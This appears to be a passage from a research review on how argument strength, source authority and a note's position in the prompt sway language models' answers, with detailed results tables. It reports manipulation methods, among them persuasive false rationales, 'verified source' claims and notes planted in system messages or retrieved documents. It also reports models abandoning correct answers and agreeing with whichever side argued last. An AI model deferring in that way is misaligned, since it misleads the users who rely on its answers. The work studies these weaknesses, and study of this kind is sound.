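Another option is to vary question difficulty, since people who know little about a subject can't easily evaluate arguments about it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, asked a model each exam question seven times in different ways, then labeled questions "known" if the model always got them right and "boundary" if it got them right three to five times. But a model has more reason to defer to an expert when it is unsure, so a larger A on hard questions might reflect good reasoning rather than a shortcut. It is therefore better to vary difficulty in addition to the thinking budget, not in place of it, and to vary the budget separately at each level of difficulty.

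Adding distracting text to a prompt would be like exposing people to noise or having them hold a nine-digit number in mind. Such distractions use up memory and attention that people need for the message. A language model can use every word of its prompt when it writes each new word, so irrelevant sentences may do little to reduce its capacity to process the message. They also lengthen the prompt and can change the message's position in it. Telling a model that the decision is important to it has a different weakness, because the model may just write what an involved person would say.

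None of these substitutes is enough alone. But if, on equally difficult questions, S rose and A fell both with a larger budget and with less distraction, the result would be hard to explain as a side effect of one setting.

### Controls

A message can change a model's answer just by being present. In Ni's experiment, adding unrelated everyday sentences to a note that recommended a wrong answer lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points. Extra material can also make a message more persuasive. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), attaching a model's written thinking to its message raised the rate at which it persuaded other models by about 21 points on average. That gain may come partly from better reasons and partly from length. An experimenter should therefore compare strong arguments with weak ones of the same length, and include trials with no message, with a neutral note that recommends no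 answer, and with an unrelated note.

Length-matched filler can also change how strongly other features of the prompt affect a model's response. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models conflicting reports and added structured but irrelevant material to some of the prompts. In one model, this material reduced the effect of report order from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Without the filler condition, a researcher who added helpful explanations might have credited them with the whole improvement.

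A test should change only the words that identify the speaker and keep the message in the same place, since moving it can change error rates by tens of points. Ni replaced "Note from another participant" with a named professor of the relevant subject and left the rest of the note unchanged. To test A alone, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used equally plausible conflicting facts, so that a preference for one could not come from its content. Speakers should also have no obvious reason to favour either side. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), the effect of naming a source depended on the argument's content, and a likely explanation in the most prominent cases was how well the argument matched the source's expected position. One such case was a national-security argument attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. A mismatch like that may make a model doubt the attribution rather than the speaker's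 expertise.

Where questions have known answers, measuring how well a model takes advice requires two rates. The yield rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up after wrong advice, and the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after correct advice. Both are needed because a model that never changes its answers has a perfect yield rate of zero but also corrects none of its mistakes. Ni found a less extreme case on boundary questions. A bare claim that a wrong option was correct overturned 27.6% of the model's correct answers, but only 1.9% when the prompt also contained the model's earlier reasoning and answer. Including these also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected by a bare correct claim from 80.2% to 23.3%. Both rates need a comparison without advice, because models sometimes change their answers unprompted. In the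 same experiment, 5.2% of the initially correct answers were wrong on a second run without advice.

Missing answers can also bias these rates. Ni's model failed to finish its response most often when the advice was strongest, so Ni recalculated each comparison twice, counting every unfinished response first against it and then for it.

Recording only the final answer misses smaller changes. The undecided recipient in the earlier worked example should choose B after hearing it from either speaker, but with 90% confidence after the expert and 60% after the novice. Measured by final answers, A is zero, although the source changed the recipient's confidence by 30 points. For one-word answers, an experimenter can read the probabilities that the model assigns to each option. When the model reasons first, its probability depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the experimenter has to run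 the same prompt many times and count. Numerical questions offer another measure. Pradhan and Goley calculated how far an estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst:

index = (model's estimate − average of others) / (analyst's estimate − average of others)

If the others average 46% and the analyst says 75%, an estimate of 60.5% scores 0.5.

If A is small, the model may have failed to detect the cue, or it may have detected the cue and given it no weight. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues asked the model in one conversation which source had the better record, and in another which report to believe. They then swapped the two records and measured how often the model changed which report it believed. Some models identified the better source almost every time but rarely changed which report they believed. The two questions have to be in separate conversations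 because answering the first would draw the model's attention to the cue just before the second.

Finally, the training data of language models almost certainly includes reports of persuasion experiments. If a prompt attributes a proposal for comprehensive exams to a national commission or a high-school class, the model may reproduce the published result instead of responding as it normally would to advice. New topics and speakers reduce this risk. The experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what each prompt is meant to test, and repeat the analysis without the prompts whose purpose it identifies.

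### The source-override index

Dividing A by S gives a single number for how much the source counts relative to the content. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, call this ratio the source-override index:

index = |effect of the cue| / |effect of the content|

A score above 1 means the cue matters more than the content. The imaginary model in the first table would score about 3.1 with little thinking and 0.13 with a lot.

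Liao and Cao tested seven vision-language models on screenshots of news articles. Each article had two versions with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, while the "red-flag" version used anonymous sources and sensational framing. Each article appeared under the name of a reputable outlet, such as Reuters, or a less reputable one, such as the *National Enquirer*. The model then answered yes or no to whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and the researchers recorded the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they examined most closely, were as follows:

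| Log-odds of "credible" | Well-sourced | Red-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Less reputable outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet determined the answer whenever it conflicted with the content. Changing the outlet moved the log-odds by about 5.8, and changing the content moved them by about 3.3, which gives an index of 1.79 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.36). Liao and Cao repeated the measurement with four other cues: the web address, the byline, the page format, and whether the text cited a named expert or an anonymous person.

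| Source-override index | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-14B | LLaVA-OV-7B | SmolVLM-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | 3.44 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Web address | 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 1.33 | 3.13 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Author | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Format | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
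| Expert in text | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The outlet outweighed the content in five of the seven models, and the web address did so in four. A famous journalist's byline and a named expert had far less effect than the content in every model. Page format had an index above 1 only in InternVL3-2B, where its effect was not statistically reliable. The index can be large only because the content effect in its denominator is small, so it should always be reported with both effects.

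The choice of question probably explains much of the outlet's advantage. Liao and Cao asked whether the *source* was credible, and an outlet's name is excellent evidence of its credibility. The model's ranking of outlets also agreed closely with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news organisations (a rank correlation of 0.88 across eight outlets). When the prompt told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet, the index fell from 1.79 to 0.05. Asking whether the article's main claim was true would have been a fairer test of whether the source overrides the content. The index also depends on the materials, since the *New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* may be further apart than the two versions of each article. It is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same materials than for measuring how much any model trusts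 sources in general.

The results fit a single route at least as well as two. Better sourcing raised the log-odds by 3.29 for reputable outlets and by 3.21 for the others, so the model gave the content about the same weight for both kinds of outlet. Liao and Cao also copied parts of the model's internal activity from one article to another, and found that the effects of outlet and content passed through the same layers with nearly equal efficiency. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), patterns of internal activity associated with cited evidence, source credibility and consensus each changed how models responded to the other cues. But neither experiment varied how much the models thought, so neither could have detected a change of route.

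### The nearest experiments so far

No published experiment on language models appears to cross argument strength, source credibility and opportunity to think, and report S and A at each level of thinking. Several include two of these factors. Zhang and colleagues crossed the reliability of sources with the quality and independence of their evidence, and Liao and Cao crossed source with content, but neither study varied the opportunity to think. Ni varied the speaker and compared bare claims with rationales, but kept the model's built-in thinking mode off and did not compare strong and weak rationales for the same answer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked models to rate the logic of comments under different source labels and repeated the test with step-by-step reasoning. Its labels distinguished human from AI writers, so it provides little evidence about the effect of expertise.

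Pradhan and Goley came closest. They varied the analyst's evidence and whether another participant in the chat wrote as a senior figure or as a peer. They ran the experiment on four models, with thinking on and off. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a valid method and statistics to a bare claim raised the analyst's influence, as measured by the index above, by 0.24 to 0.53 with thinking and by 0.11 to 0.48 without. Valid and impossible statistics had nearly the same influence in both modes, so S was close to zero under the stricter definition of strength, and thinking did not increase it.

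The senior figure's status changed the index by no more than 0.013 in any model, but this can't serve as A, because the senior figure wasn't the person making the argument. Pradhan and Goley did give the analyst one source cue, a remark suggesting a personal interest in the conclusion. It also made little difference, but they reported its effect only for the models with thinking on. If the trials without thinking varied the same remark, a reanalysis could measure A for that cue with thinking both on and off.

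## Do stronger arguments move models more than weaker ones?

An argument is valid if its reasons support its conclusion, and persuasive if it changes minds. A well-written fallacy can be persuasive without being valid. Experimenters can measure persuasiveness by counting changed answers, but they need an independent standard to judge validity, and few experiments on language models have had one. Most of the evidence on strong and weak arguments therefore concerns persuasiveness, and much of it comes from comparing an argument with no argument.

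### The tests of 2024

By 2024, developers were connecting models to search engines so that they could answer questions from web pages. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what happens when those pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find passages supporting each answer. Five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, then read one passage for each side and answered from that text alone. The researchers scored each passage by its win rate:

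win rate = (comparisons in which the model gives the passage's answer) / (all comparisons with opposing passages)

Each passage was compared with at least five others, and each pair was shown in both orders so that any preference for the first passage would cancel out.

To find out which features mattered, Wan and colleagues had a language model edit the passages. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this baseline, adding scientific references or a neutral tone either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Making a passage look more relevant raised the win rate substantially, even when the only change was to open with a statement that the text was about the question.

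They concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important. The opening line gives no reason to believe the passage, so its effect is clearly that of a peripheral cue. Ignoring the references or the neutral tone is less obviously a mistake, because a reference that a language model inserts on request is poor evidence, and tone is itself a peripheral cue. Adding information was the edit closest to strengthening the argument, and it generally didn't help either, but extra information doesn't always improve an argument.

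The models' own ratings were also a poor guide to which passages changed their answers. When the models rated single passages for convincingness from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell strong arguments from weak ones. They used 833 political debates from debate.org, where visitors voted on which side had argued more convincingly. The possible verdicts were "Pro", "Con" and "Tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of voters in 60.5% of debates, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%). Llama 2 agreed with the majority in 24.9%.

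This test defines the stronger argument as the one that more voters found convincing. A model could score well by predicting which fallacies appeal to voters, so GPT-4's result is evidence about persuasiveness, not validity. Predicting the voters' verdict is also a different task from deciding what to believe after reading the debate.

### Adding an argument to an answer

Later experiments measured how arguments affect a model's own judgements. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 commonsense questions and picked the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for and another against each of the 200 answers. For example, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs. Human raters and 17 models then rated each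 answer's plausibility from 1 to 5.

On average, an argument for a wrong answer raised the models' rating of that answer by 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on the question set and the group of models. An argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The length of the argument made almost no difference.

The ratings also show how well the raters could still tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table below gives the average rating of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, calculated from the published means.

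| Correct minus wrong (points) | No argument | Case for | Case against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI models | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other models | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings that people and models gave to correct and wrong answers. This is partly because a correct answer that already scores 4.3 can't rise much on the scale. But that limit doesn't explain why the gap also shrank when raters saw the cases for and against an answer. If they had weighed validity, the case for a correct answer should usually have persuaded them more than the case against it, and the gap should have stayed wide.

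GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against every answer, so the existence of an argument was no evidence for or against the answer. A sensible rater might still have changed their rating a little, because they could read about a possibility they had overlooked.

One difference between people and models was that an argument for a correct answer raised the models' ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points but lowered people's by about the same amount. Palta and colleagues suggest that people took the defence of something obvious as a sign that it was open to doubt.

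### A persuasive case for a wrong answer

Ni examined arguments in more detail, testing one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The main experiment used 300 "known" questions, which the model had answered correctly in every preliminary test. A note in the prompt recommended the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. The model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before answering.

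The note had up to three parts:

- **Speaker.** The note came from the session organiser, a named professor of the subject or another participant.
- **Certainty.** It either asserted that the answer was, say, B, or said that it was probably B but that the speaker was not sure.
- **Rationale.** It either stopped there, as a bare claim, or continued with a false rationale. Claude Opus 5.5 had written these rationales under an instruction to make them as persuasive as possible.

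Ni put the same note at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions, which precede the user's message), at the top of the user's message just before the question, or after the answer options. Without a note, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong. With a note, its error rates were as follows.

| Error rate (%) | Organiser, assertive | Organiser, hedged | Professor, assertive | Professor, hedged | Participant, assertive | Participant, hedged |
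|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim, system message | 19.9 | 7.2 | 20.1 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Bare claim, before question | 29.3 | 9.3 | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Bare claim, after options | 49.9 | 12.2 | 45.7 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 6.6 |
| False rationale, system message | 89.1 | 56.4 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 39.9 |
| False rationale, before question | 90.0 | 64.5 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| False rationale, after options | 81.9 | 32.0 | 78.5 | 30.3 | 26.8 | 21.0 |

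One paragraph could raise the model's error rate from 0.9% to 90.0%. Adding the false rationale increased errors for every speaker, wording and position. Length alone can't explain this, because unrelated sentences of similar length reduced errors. A persuasive but invalid argument therefore greatly changed this model's answers. When a note recommended the correct option and gave a true rationale, the model made no errors in the responses it completed.

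A bare claim produced the most errors when the note came after the options, whereas a claim with a false rationale produced the fewest there. Averaged over the organiser and the participant, the bare claim produced errors on 10.9% of questions when the note was in the system message, about 14% when it came just before the question and 21.7% when it came after the options. With the false rationale, the rates were about 62%, 67.2% and 40.4%. The same pattern appeared when Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt, although position then had much less effect on bare claims.

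Error rates differed by only a few points between notes in the system message and notes at the top of the user's message, so what mattered was whether the model read the note before or after the question. The note had the same reasons and the same named speaker in every position, so it was equally good evidence, and a model that only weighed evidence would not have made 27 points more errors when the note came before the question.

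#### Authority and tone

Attributing the note to the organiser or the professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points when the note made a bare claim and about 25 points when it included the false rationale. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 points without the rationale and 27 points with it. Error rates for the organiser and the professor differed by less than two points on average.

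Part of the increase comes from using percentages, because bare claims from a participant started near 0%. When the rates in the table are converted to log-odds to allow for this, the effect of assertive wording is almost the same without a rationale (1.3) as with one (1.4). The effect of authority still grows when a rationale is added, from about 0.75 to about 1.3.

In Ni's experiment, authority mattered more when a note gave reasons than when it contained only a claim and a name. If authority merely replaced argument, it should have mattered less once there were reasons to examine. Hahn and colleagues' Bayesian model can explain the result, because in it a report counts for more when its source is reliable. Alternatively, the professor's name may have led the language model to read a doubtful step charitably, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's careful readers did with ambiguous messages. But a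 model that had checked the argument properly would have rejected it regardless of who made it.

The experiment compares a persuasive false rationale with no rationale. Because it has no unpersuasive rationale for the same wrong option, it doesn't test whether stronger arguments move models more than weaker ones. The model may have responded to the quality of the argument or simply to the presence of something that looked like one. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the 300 questions and adding a clumsy rationale of the same length.

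The results also come from a single model with its built-in thinking mode switched off. Some of the benchmark's official answers are doubtful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed 11.2% of those it checked, but the effect of position remained when Ni excluded the disputed questions.

#### When the model can see its earlier reasoning

In a second experiment, Ni first recorded the model's reasoning and answer to each question, then gave it advice from "another participant". In some trials, Ni showed the model the recorded text before the advice, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution. The results below are for 100 "boundary" questions, which the model had answered correctly only some of the time.

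| Text shown before the advice | Correct answers lost: no advice | Bare wrong claim | With false rationale | Wrong answers corrected: no advice | Bare correct claim | With true rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Own reasoning and answer | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Same text, quoted as another's | 0.0% | 1.0% | 16.1% | 15.7% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
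| Own answer only | 3.7% | 8.4% | 30.9% | 29.6% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

When the model could see its earlier reasoning, it almost never gave up a correct answer in response to a bare claim, but it gave up a fifth of its correct answers after a false rationale. The reasoning protected correct answers about equally well whether the prompt attributed it to the model or to someone else. So the model was probably not just defending an answer because it had given it, but Ni could not rule out a small effect of ownership.

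The same text made mistakes harder to correct. After allowing for corrections that happened without advice, it made a correct claim with no rationale 40 points less likely to fix a mistake, though the uncertainty is wide (15 to 64 points). When the advice included a true rationale, the reduction was only 7 points, which could be chance.

Without the earlier text, a true rationale raised the correction rate by 15 points and a false one raised the yield rate by 13. With the text, the increases were 48 and 19 points. This wider gap is the best sign in the experiment that the model responds to reasons. The model might have recognised that the true rationales were better. But only the true rationales opposed faulty reasoning, which may be easier to overturn than sound reasoning, even with a poor argument. Testing an invalid argument for the correct answer would show which explanation is right.

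### Better and worse persuaders

Another approach is to keep the conclusion fixed and change who argues for it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who argued with an assistant over five turns. A separate model judged which side the assistant took in its last reply. They tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, ranging from the death penalty to vaccine safety, all in Brazilian Portuguese. Three models of different ability took turns playing the user.

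| Assistants won over | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sabiazinho-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion beforehand | 83.6% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Opposite opinion beforehand | 71.0% | 59.3% | 58.6% |

The gap between the strongest and weakest persuader was 6.3 points when the assistant started out neutral and 12.4 points when it had to abandon an opinion. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that the quality of an argument matters mainly when it has to overcome an existing opinion.

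That conclusion has only weak support. With 110 conversations per persuader, the 6.3-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be zero or larger than 12. The 12.4-point gap is more reliable because it comes from about 200 conversations per persuader. The two gaps differ by about 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14.

Nogueira and colleagues' neutral cases give a stronger result, because Opus argued for the claim and against it in separate conversations for each of the 55 combinations of assistant and topic. Opus failed to persuade the assistant in only 18 of the 110 conversations, so the assistant must have ended up agreeing with both sides in at least 37 of the 55 combinations, even if every failure belonged to a different one. An assistant that weighed the arguments would not so regularly adopt whichever position it had just heard, even though opposite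 positions can both have good arguments.

Results also varied more between assistants than between persuaders. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 gave up an existing opinion in 6 to 27% of conversations, whichever persuader they faced. Mistral Large 3 did so in 94% of conversations when Opus argued and 61% when Haiku did. Since the persuaders wrote freely and adapted to the replies, Opus may have done better because of sounder reasons, more forceful wording or quicker answers to objections.

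### Legal arguments

Courts are a useful setting for this question because a judge who hears both sides can't simply agree with the last speaker. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty AI judges, using various models and reasoning settings, each read the facts and one argument per side, then decided the case.

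The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. A judge that paid no attention to the quality of advocacy should therefore let each advocate win about half the time. They measured departures from that as

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials against each other. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

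Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate in each pair won 58 to 70% of trials, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, it won 63 to 91%. The advocate therefore substantially influenced the outcome, even though the facts and the law were the same.

A judge can score low because it has its own view of the case or because it can't tell the arguments apart. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning and the much smaller GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning both scored around 0.1 or less. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, GPT-5.1 changed its decision in 17% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 58%. When the judges saw only an argument against the decision they had reached on the facts alone, GPT-5.1 changed its decision in 17% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 82%. So GPT-5-nano seems to have been easy to persuade, with opposing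 arguments largely offsetting each other when it saw both.

To separate legal content from presentation, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51 and 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically reliable on its own, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. The summaries helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1. Content therefore influenced the judges, though apparently not by much.

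The number of arguments affected some judges, but in different directions. All four versions of Qwen3 favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Petty and colleagues had warned that people might treat the number of arguments as a cue, and the Qwen results are consistent with that.

None of this establishes that the winning arguments were legally better. The cases had no agreed right answer, and Suttle and Lillis picked the four advocates because preliminary studies suggested that some persuaded models more than others. O'Keefe criticised the human experiments for the same circularity. As a partial check, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the models did. The models ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs,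 little better than chance, so their judgement is a weak standard too.

### Arguments classed as strong or weak in advance

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to the design of the original persuasion experiments. They gave ten models the materials from four studies of American political opinion. One of these, a 2013 study, used strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill on immigrants who had come to the country as children. The models gave their opinion of each policy and rated the strength of the arguments on each side.

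Pate and colleagues then found that the models' opinions followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. They compared average opinion with how much higher the supporting arguments were rated than the opposing ones, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.79 for people and ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 for the models. In another of the four studies, on tax cuts and an education bill, it was 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.66 for the models.

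The models' ratings of the arguments had a weak to moderate correlation with human ratings in the 2013 study (0.23 to 0.52) and almost none in the other (−0.08 to 0.18). People had rated how effective they found the arguments, so these correlations don't show that the models were worse judges of validity. They also don't isolate the effect of argument strength, because the experimental conditions also varied how divided the political parties were. Many models declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough responses in all four studies.

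Unlike these studies, Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats had a clear standard of validity, and the strength of an argument by that standard made almost no difference. This can't be fully explained by the models failing to notice the flaws, because they could spot the impossible confidence interval when asked to review it.

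## How far does the authority of a source move a model?

The model in Ni's study accepted wrong answers about 10 points more often when they were attributed to a professor than to another participant, with no reasons given. A note that contains only a speaker and an answer is the simplest test of authority because it includes no argument. But this test can make sensible deference look like a mistake, since a title is some evidence that an answer is right and the model may be less reliable than the speaker.

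### Job titles

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering algebra, law and medicine. They added a line after each question saying which answer a person favoured. The person had one of four levels of expertise and endorsed either the correct answer or a wrong one. Including the version with no endorsement, each question had nine versions.

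The clearest gradient came from a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and tested on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It answered 54.3% correctly without an endorsement.

| Speaker | Accuracy after a correct endorsement | Accuracy after a wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% (−12.7 points) | 52.4% (−1.9) |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% (−4.9) | 51.0% (−3.3) |
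| Chief medical resident | 65.9% (+11.6) | 45.0% (−9.3) |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% (+38.1) | 18.7% (−35.6) |

Most of the effect appears at the highest level of authority. At the lowest, the model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one, as if the endorsement were evidence against an answer. That would make sense only if first-year students did worse than chance. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern.

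Mammen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. This model's entropy rose by 0.11 to 0.13 after a wrong endorsement from a student or resident, so it became slightly less certain. Its entropy fell by 0.26 after a wrong endorsement from a physician, so it became more confident even though it was also wrong far more often. Disagreement from an expert should usually make a recipient less sure, unless the recipient trusts the expert much more than itself.

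Whether this deference is a mistake depends on how often physicians are right. If a physician is right with probability r, the model's accuracy after hearing one is

0.924 × r + 0.187 × (1 − r)

This exceeds the original 54.3% whenever r is above about 48%. Any qualified physician should score higher than that on a medical exam, so deferring to real physicians would have improved this model's score. Deferring only when it was unsure could have improved the score further, but average accuracy does not show whether the model deferred selectively.

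Deference is even easier to defend for models that scored close to chance without help. On four-option MedQA questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 25.7% right unaided, Phi-4 27.2% and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think 27.7%. All 11 models scored between 18 and 36% on the algebra questions. These low scores are a likely reason that models were most easily swayed in mathematics, a result Mammen and colleagues found interesting because mathematics is the most objective of the subjects. Models with higher unaided scores provide stronger evidence. Phi-4-Reasoning's MedQA score fell from 69.5% unaided to 31.6% when a physician endorsed a wrong answer.

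The second limit is that Mammen and colleagues read off the probability of each answer letter without letting the models write anything, so the "reasoning" models could not reason in text. The finding that these models were about as susceptible as the others is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The method probably also understated some models' ability to answer the questions. Adding a first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy from 25.7% to 47.7%. Ruling out that answer and guessing among the other three would have given only 33%, so the endorsement probably changed how the model handled the answer format.

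*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, which were allowed to think before answering. The prompt attributed a particular answer to a professor, "my friend" or "my dog". The professor moved the models most, but the dog also moved them, about as much as the friend did. Some of the effect of naming an expert therefore comes from mentioning an answer at all, regardless of who it is attributed to.

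The effect had roughly the form that Bayes' theorem predicts. A source of fixed reliability should add a constant amount to the log-odds of the answer it suggests, and the average shift was nearly constant for answers whose starting probability was between 10 and 90%. The size of the shift was harder to justify. On a four-option question, if a predictor is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, its suggestion should change the log-odds by

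ln[3r / (1 − r)]

The result is zero when r is 25%, the rate for guessing, and negative when r is lower. Guo and colleagues told two of the models how accurate a predictor was, and both moved substantially towards its answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. They should have ruled out an option chosen by a predictor that is never right. The models moved away from an option when the prompt stated that it was not the answer, so their failure was in inferring this from the predictor's accuracy. Larger models may do better at this.

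### A "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (September 2026) tested a stronger label on eight models in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. Each trivia question had two possible answers, and the prompt included a note that "the verified source" gave the wrong one as correct. The models answered in one short sentence.

| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Yield rate after the note |
|---|---|---|
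| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

OLMo-3.1 got more than half of these two-option questions wrong without a note, so many of the correct answers it later changed were probably guesses. Guessing cannot explain Grok's result, because Grok answered nine in ten questions correctly without a note and then changed seven in eight of those answers after a note was added.

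The note hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, although the scoring program could read only 77% of them. Even if every unreadable answer after the note had been wrong, Gemini's error rate would have been about 25%, half that of GPT-5.4, which had the next lowest rate. The same note can therefore have almost no effect on one model and overturn most of another's correct answers.

Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note in the five open-weight models. The weakest note said that one source suggested the answer might be X. A firmer one said that X was "strongly suggested" but named no source. In every model, the weakest note produced the fewest wrong answers and mentioning a verified source produced the most. Gemma-4's error rate was 10% without a note, 13% with the weakest note, 21% with the firmer one, and 66 or 67% with two notes that mentioned a verified source. The wordings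 differ in certainty as well as authority, but for Gemma-4 most of the increase came with the claim of verification.

#### Sources and users

The same wrong answer had much less effect on some models when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of it than when it came from a verified source. The source added 79.6 points to Grok's error rate, and the user added 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source added 34.5 points, while the user lowered the error rate by 3.1 points. GPT-OSS and Gemma-4 also responded far more to the source. The user's effect was 85% as large as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% as large in OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

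One possible reason is that developers train models not to give in to users, and this training may not carry over to sources. This would fit other evidence that a user's claimed expertise matters little. But the two notes also differed in confidence and position, with the source's note before the question and the user's after it. Kumar and Chopra ran a follow-up on three models in which they kept the claim identical and changed only a field naming the speaker as a "verified expert source" or "user". The speaker still mattered, but less than the first comparison suggests. In GPT-OSS, the gap between source and user was 86.5 points with the original style of wording and 38.9 with the matched wording. The gap also shrank by more than half in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, even though the user no longer claimed any expertise.

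#### Does the prompt vouch for the source?

These prompts don't identify who verified the source. The note is part of the question, so a natural reading is that the person asking has checked the source or wants an answer based on it. If a model accepts this and treats verified sources as 99% accurate, it should lower its confidence in its own answer from 95% to 16%. It would then be right to switch to the source's answer, and the person who wrote the false note would be responsible for the error. The trivia test can't distinguish this cooperative reading from a bias towards authority.

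A separate run by Kumar and Chopra gives a little evidence about why models follow the endorsement. They moved it into the developer's system message or into a block of text presented as a retrieved document. If models follow the endorsement because the prompt's author vouches for it, it should have at least as much effect in the system message and less in a document, where it lacks that backing.

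| Wrong answers | Note with the question | System message | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 89.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.7% | 42.9% | 64.0% |

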